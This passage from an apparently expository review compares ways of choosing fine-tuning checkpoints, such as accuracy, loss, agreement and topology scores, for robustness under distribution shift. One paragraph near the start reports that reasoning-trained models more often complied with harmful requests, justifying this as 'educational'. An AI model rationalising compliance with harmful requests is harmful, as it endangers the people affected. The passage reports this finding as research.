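The recovery depended on the training data, the model's size and how aggressive the training was. When Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, there was little or no recovery, and the 14B model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Its MATH500 score also fell slightly, so anyone selecting by accuracy would have rejected that training. Smaller models recovered less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test. Very aggressive training, with a high learning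 rate that never decreased, eventually lowered both maths and OOD scores. A milder version lowered some of the OOD scores late in training, and the maths scores may not have revealed that decline.

Worked reasoning may matter more than the subject of the training problems. Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, is very similar to Jin and colleagues' card game. After training on Countdown examples with long reasoning, Qwen3-14B improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate science and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming, but its instruction-following score fell by about three points.

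The findings of Ren and colleagues don't fully overturn those of Jin and colleagues. The 3B model in Jin and colleagues' study also trained on long maths solutions, and its OOD scores were still falling at checkpoint 2,400. The model's small size might explain the difference, since Ren and colleagues found weak recovery in small models, but the two studies didn't test the same model on the same data.

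Safety did not recover in any of the three models Ren and colleagues tested. After training on long maths solutions, the models complied with harmful requests more often. A search for typical phrases found reasoning that justified complying, such as calling the request educational, in 67.3% of the trained models' responses and 6.3% of the base model's. Training on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning reduced safety much less. The checkpoint that is best at maths, science and programming can therefore be one of the least safe.

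### Robust to which shift?

These results suggest that a run may have no single most robust checkpoint. Boglioni and colleagues tested this on natural language inference. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from one dataset and measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others throughout each run.

Scores on two OOD tests may rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated each checkpoint's residual from a trend fitted to checkpoints of the same model, then correlated the residuals for each pair of OOD tests. If some checkpoints were robust in general, most of the correlations would be positive. Instead, the sign varied from model to model, so a checkpoint that did unusually well on one OOD test did not reliably do so on another. Neither model size nor the choice of training dataset explained the pattern.

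Individual correlations may be due to chance. A model changes gradually, so neighbouring checkpoints have similar residuals, and two slowly drifting series can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. With only three runs per setting, chance correlations are likely, both positive and negative. The results are therefore stronger evidence that general robustness is hard to find among checkpoints than that any particular pair of tests conflicts.

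OOD accuracy followed ID accuracy to some extent, which is why Boglioni and colleagues controlled for ID accuracy. But high ID accuracy still leaves OOD accuracy very uncertain, as the table shows for two large models. For each run, the table uses the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (many kinds of text) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
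| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS (sentences with reordered words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT was 16 points better than OLMo2 on the science questions but 20 points worse on the reordered sentences. An engineer who validated on only one of these shifts could easily choose the wrong model for the other.

### Accuracy, loss or the last checkpoint

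If choosing checkpoints by accuracy finds robust ones, it should at least find ones that are accurate on new questions of the same kind. Chang and colleagues tested this in 60 runs of maths fine-tuning, covering 19 combinations of model, data and settings. They chose checkpoints from each run using about 300 validation questions, then measured their accuracy on separate test questions. They tried choosing by accuracy, by validation loss, and by a rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This rule picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among the run's checkpoints.

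| Rule | Gain over lowest validation loss | Gain over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy of generated answers | +0.71 points (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy clearly beat choosing it by loss, but mainly because the lowest-loss checkpoint was about 0.7 points worse than the last one. Choosing by accuracy was not measurably better than keeping the last checkpoint. It helped in nine of the 19 combinations and hurt in ten. A repetition on 12 new runs with common-sense questions gave nearly the same result, with a gain of 1.05 points over choosing by loss and 0.09 over keeping the last checkpoint.

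All of these are ID tests, so they don't measure robustness, but they do limit how much we can expect from selecting checkpoints by accuracy. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points in measured accuracy, yet choosing the apparent best gave no advantage over the last checkpoint on new questions from the same source. Its lead on the validation questions was largely luck, which won't carry over to a shifted test. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 300 improved selection by accuracy by 0.32 points.

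Ruan and colleagues (2025) did compare selection rules under distribution shift. According to a summary of the study by Chang and colleagues, selecting by validation accuracy and selecting by perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, led to different trade-offs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in a small RL study, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*. They trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on school maths problems, saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the selected ones on four harder collections. The checkpoint with the highest validation reward scored 0.1 points lower than the last checkpoint when the published scores are averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test. This agrees with the ID result of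 Chang and colleagues, but on problems harder than those used in training.

The paper's own rule uses the training records instead of a validation set. It takes the questions from the last few steps before each checkpoint and measures the model's uncertainty on each by the average negative log-probability of the words in its answers. It then scores the checkpoint by its average reward on the most uncertain few percent, on the reasoning that easy questions no longer distinguish one checkpoint from another. The checkpoints it chose scored an average of 0.7 points higher than the last checkpoint and did better in eight of the 12 combinations. The evidence is weak, because there were only three runs per model, one of the tests has only a few dozen problems, and some scores varied between runs by more than the average gain. Still, the rule needs almost no extra computation, and it would be worth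 testing on larger models and other kinds of shift.

### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow SFT with RL, so the checkpoint they select may be a starting point for RL rather than the model they deploy. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the most accurate model after SFT is also the most accurate after RL. They trained hundreds of models, varying either the training schedule or the choice of examples, and measured accuracy on seven maths tests before and after RL.

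They compared accuracy with two other predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. The table gives the rank correlation of each predictor with accuracy after RL.

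| What varied | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training schedule | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Training schedule | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT was a useful predictor of accuracy after RL, but the weakest of the three. It was least reliable when a model had repeated the same examples many times or had trained only on short ones. For instance, eight passes through the data gave higher accuracy after SFT than two passes, but clearly lower accuracy after RL. Pass@64 probably predicts better because RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that has narrowed to one way of solving each problem may score well on single attempts but leave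 RL little to reinforce.

Held-out loss worked well for Kang and colleagues because they were predicting which model still had room to improve, whereas Chang and colleagues found it the worse rule for picking the checkpoint that answers best now. But Kang and colleagues measured only maths accuracy and compared separately trained models, so their results don't show which checkpoint will be robust after RL.

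In the card game, Jin and colleagues started RL from 16 checkpoints of their Qwen run and measured OOD accuracy before and after. RL lowered OOD accuracy when it started from checkpoints 100 to 300, raised it by 1.3 to 5.6 points from each of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it by 3.0 to 9.4 points from each of the five later ones. A single difference of this size could be due to chance on a test of 234 questions, but eight gains in a row followed by five losses are unlikely to be. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL needs both right and wrong answers to learn from, and that a model produces such a mixture only at intermediate accuracy.

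The checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy before RL, 67.5%, had 9.8% OOD accuracy after RL. The highest OOD accuracy after RL, 19.7%, came from a checkpoint that had started with 46.6% ID accuracy.

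## What evidence would show that selection by accuracy is reliable?

A direct test has to measure how much robustness an engineer loses by keeping the most accurate checkpoint instead of the most robust one from the same run. Few of these studies measured that loss. Most reported correlations, or compared the average results of several selection rules without measuring how robust the best checkpoint in each run was.

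### Selection regret

Suppose that a rule r keeps the checkpoint cᵣ from a training run, and write A(c) for the OOD accuracy of checkpoint c. The rule's selection regret is

regret(r) = max A(c) − A(cᵣ),

where the maximum covers every checkpoint the run saved. Regret is zero if the rule kept the best one. The invented run below has five checkpoints and faces two different shifts.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, shift A | OOD accuracy, shift B |
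|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 80% | 52% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 91% | 58% | 60.1% |
| 5 (last) | 90% | 61% | 60.0% |
| Correlation with ID accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Selecting by ID accuracy keeps checkpoint 4. Under shift A, the correlation is high, but the regret is 66 − 58 = 8 points. The correlation comes from the two early checkpoints, which do badly on both tests. Among the last three, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Keeping the last checkpoint would have a regret of 5 points, and picking one of the last three at random would have an average regret of 4.3. Under shift B, ID accuracy barely predicts OOD accuracy, but the regret is only 0.1 points because all five checkpoints have about the same OOD accuracy.

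Measured regret tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 1.5 points too high on average, so any rule will seem to have that much regret. Researchers can instead find the best checkpoint on half of the OOD data and calculate regret on the other half. This estimate tends to be too low, because the checkpoint that scores highest on one half may not actually be the best. On average, the true regret lies between the two estimates. Comparing two rules on the same run avoids the problem, because the best checkpoint's accuracy cancels out.

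In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured a relative version of this gap on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, using test data without a distribution shift. When every training run finished, choosing a checkpoint by the target metric, such as accuracy, often gave gaps similar to or smaller than those from choosing by validation loss. When the same criterion also decided when to stop training, the target metric could give larger gaps. A study of checkpoint selection should therefore let every run finish.

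### Designing the study

A convincing study needs many training runs across several tasks, models and random seeds, with dozens of checkpoints from each run. Testing one run on a million questions would measure that run precisely but reveal little about other runs, so the uncertainty intervals should describe variation between runs.

The vision experiments of Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how many runs are enough. When they compared two selection rules on 360 runs, the 95% interval for the difference in OOD accuracy was 0.56 points wide, which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between runs. With that much variation, it would take about 28 runs to measure an average difference to within one point, and about 110 to measure it to within half a point. With five runs, the margin of error would be more than three points.

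Those figures were calculated as if the runs were independent, but runs that share a model and dataset may behave alike. Chang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole configurations of model, data and settings, so that runs that differed only in seed stayed together.

The researchers should choose the shifts before they see any results, because someone who tries twenty shifts can probably find one that supports either conclusion. For a language model, the shifts might include text from a new source, misspelled questions, reworded instructions and a test for a known shortcut. The researchers should report the result for each shift separately, since Boglioni and colleagues found that a checkpoint's advantage on one OOD test may not carry over to another.

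The data for judging a checkpoint must also be separate from the data for selecting it. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) gives an example from software that brightens dark photographs. In one benchmark, the reference pictures for the test set are darker than those for the training set. Choosing checkpoints on the test set instead of on validation images raised the test score by 0.92 decibels in one run and 2.03 in another. Both times, the chosen checkpoint came from early in training, still left pictures too dark, and had a validation score about 3 decibels below the best. On a benchmark where validation and test scores moved together, choosing on the test set raised the score by at most 0.16 decibels.

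Selection by ID accuracy should then face three competitors:

- The last checkpoint, which needs no validation data.
- A random late checkpoint. If accuracy can't beat this, it adds nothing to the knowledge that late checkpoints are usually good.
- The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a small labelled sample of shifted data. This shows whether collecting such a sample is worth the effort.

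The shifted sample needs to be large enough to show which checkpoint is more accurate. Suppose two checkpoints differ by 2 points in OOD accuracy, and on 10% of inputs one is right and the other is wrong. The better checkpoint would score higher about 81% of the time on a sample of 200 inputs, and about 98% of the time on a sample of 1,000.

The sample must also resemble the shift that matters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Accuracy on a combination left out of training was usually a worse guide for choosing a model than ID accuracy. Selecting by ID accuracy still left a large regret, with an average accuracy gap of 9.26% between the chosen models and the best available ones.

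### Results for and against the rule

Researchers should decide in advance how much regret they would accept. With a limit of one percentage point, the main outcomes are as follows.

| Average regret | Gain over the last checkpoint | Conclusion for that shift |
|---|---|---|
| Below one point | Clearly positive | Selecting by accuracy is reliable and worth the effort |
| Below one point | About zero | Selecting by accuracy is safe, but so is keeping the last checkpoint |
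| Above one point | Clearly positive | Selecting by accuracy helps but misses much better checkpoints |
| Above one point | Zero or negative | Selecting by accuracy is unreliable |

The whole interval for regret has to support the conclusion, so an interval from 0.2 to 3 points doesn't settle the question. Liu et al. and Chang et al. both warn that an interval containing zero doesn't show that two rules are equally good.

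A selection rule can also do well on average but badly in some runs. In the worst 5% of runs, Liu and colleagues' rule lost at least 3 points of OOD accuracy compared with selection by validation accuracy. A study should therefore report both the average regret and how often regret exceeds the limit.

If checkpoints chosen with the small shifted sample repeatedly scored several points better on separate OOD data, that would be the strongest evidence against selecting by accuracy. It would show that better checkpoints exist and that engineers have a practical way to find them.

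A single pair of scores, such as 90% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy, can't show whether selection by accuracy is reliable. It may be enough to reject a model for a job that requires 80% OOD accuracy, but it doesn't show whether another checkpoint from the run would have done better. Pairs from two checkpoints can disprove the claim that the more accurate one is always more robust, if the difference is too large to be noise, but they can't show how often the claim fails.

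### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Engineers often have many inputs from the setting where they will use a model but no right answers for them. In that case, they can use agreement between models to estimate OOD accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Collect at least three models trained for the same task, and measure their ID accuracies on labelled validation data.
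2. For every pair of models, measure how often they give the same answer on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Put the agreement rates on the probit scale and fit a straight line, with slope a and intercept b, that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use the same slope and intercept for accuracy:

probit(OOD accuracy) = a × probit(ID accuracy) + b.

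If a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, for example, a model with 90% ID accuracy has an estimated OOD accuracy of 79.5%. This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses the OOD agreement of each particular pair. It estimates the average of two models' OOD accuracies, on the probit scale, as

probit(OOD agreement) + a × [average probit(ID accuracy) − probit(ID agreement)].

Suppose two models have in-distribution (ID) accuracies of 90% and 88%, and agree on 91% of ID inputs and 82% of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. ALine-S estimates their average OOD accuracy at about 78.3%. But its line predicts only 80.9% agreement on OOD inputs, less than the observed 82%, so ALine-D raises the estimate to 79.5%. With three or more models, the pairs provide enough equations to estimate each model's accuracy separately.

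ALine-D relies on agreement and accuracy following nearly the same line. The table compares it with a common alternative based on confidence. The alternative sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then counts how many OOD examples are above the same threshold.

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Average error, ALine-D | Average error, confidence |
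|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 points | 1.21 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife at new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

In the last two rows, an engineer would have known from the poor fit for agreement not to trust the estimates. The fit would not have revealed the problem for CIFAR-10.2, where both fits were nearly perfect but the lines differed. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives 75.7% and the agreement line 80.2%.

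Baek and colleagues also applied ALine-D to the checkpoints of a single run. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. That is close enough to follow a model's progress, but the accuracies of the last few checkpoints may differ by much less. The estimates could still rank these checkpoints correctly if neighbouring estimates were off by nearly the same amount in the same direction, which an average error can't show.

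When the slope is positive, ALine-S gives its highest estimate to the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy, so it can't improve on selecting by ID accuracy. It is useful for judging whether that checkpoint is likely to be good enough. ALine-D can change the ranking, so it would be a natural addition to the proposed study.

### Fine-tuned models that agree too much

Agreement between models is less informative when they share most of their training. Two lightly fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may make the same mistakes on shifted data, so their agreement falls less than their accuracy. Estimates based on agreement are then higher than the models' actual out-of-distribution accuracy.

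*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tests three ways of making copies of a model differ. The image models were copies of CLIP with a newly trained last layer, and the text models were small versions of GPT-2 and OPT. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | SQuAD to Amazon reviews | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
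|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Random choice of training examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the networks started from different weights. This is a problem for checkpoint selection, because all checkpoints of one run start from the same weights. Baek and colleagues got reasonable estimates from single runs, but those networks trained for much longer and, at least on CIFAR-10, may have changed far more during training.

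Engineers can also combine models with different pretraining. Across fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and related models, the agreement and accuracy lines matched in question answering and text classification. When the starting weights also varied, the error was 3.6% on both Amazon reviews and Reddit, compared with 24.4% and 19.1% for the confidence method. The 3.6% error is lower than the best figure in the table for Amazon reviews and about the same as the best for Reddit. The approach did not work reliably for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

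### Why no label-free score works everywhere

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, score each model's predictions separately, so they don't need several similar models. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, is high when a model is confident about each input and spreads its answers across the classes. With two classes, a model that is certain of every answer scores 1 if it puts half the inputs in each class and 0.71 if it puts them all in one. A model that gives every input even odds scores 0.5. They found this the most robust of 12 scores, though such scores can work poorly when some classes are much more common than others.

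A wider comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives less encouraging results. It tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's score and true OOD accuracy for some of the datasets.

| Shifted data | Agreement | Confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
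| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Amazon reviews by new writers | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Online comments about different groups | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.78 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Agreement between models ranked them well on both text datasets, but on the two medical ones it tended to rank the worse models higher. One possible reason is that models can agree because they make the same mistakes. If two models each recognise an illness with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p rises from 20% to 40%, agreement falls from 68% to 52%.

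No method can rule out such failures without an assumption about the shift. As argued earlier, no rule using only source data always picks the best checkpoint. The same is true of rules that also use unlabelled inputs, however many, because the same inputs could have different right answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for models that output a set of possible answers. Guarantees become possible if engineers know, for instance, that the shift changes how often each input occurs but not its right answer.

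### Scoring checkpoints from ID data alone

Sometimes engineers don't even have unlabelled inputs from the new setting. In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) try to rank checkpoints using only labelled ID data. For each checkpoint, they take the network's internal representations of 100 examples per class and link two examples of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. They then measure how complex the resulting graph is, how regular its neighbourhoods are, and whether it contains loops or separate fragments.

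The final score is a weighted sum of these measures, and lower is better. Hazratian and colleagues set the weights without any OOD data. They look for weights that keep the score stable when they rotate the representations or add slight noise, but raise it when they shuffle the labels or features.

The main test used 21 checkpoints from one CIFAR-10 run. The score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and selecting by it gave the best checkpoint. On corrupted images, the regret from selecting this way rose from zero at the lowest severity to 0.42 points at the highest.

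This regret is low, but the comparison leaves out the two simplest rules, keeping the last checkpoint and keeping the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy. Either might have done equally well. Many properties of a network change steadily during training, so they can correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy without helping to choose among late checkpoints.

In another experiment, they trained networks to classify papers in a citation network and tested them on papers from different years. One measure of loops had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on those papers, but only 0.37 after they controlled for training time and validation accuracy. With the same controls, the correlation for a measure of fragmentation fell from 0.96 to −0.29.

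The evidence for language models is even more limited, covering only five models fine-tuned on MNLI. Many of the measures closely tracked MNLI accuracy, but their relation to accuracy on HANS, which tests whether models are misled by word overlap, was weaker and sometimes inconsistent.
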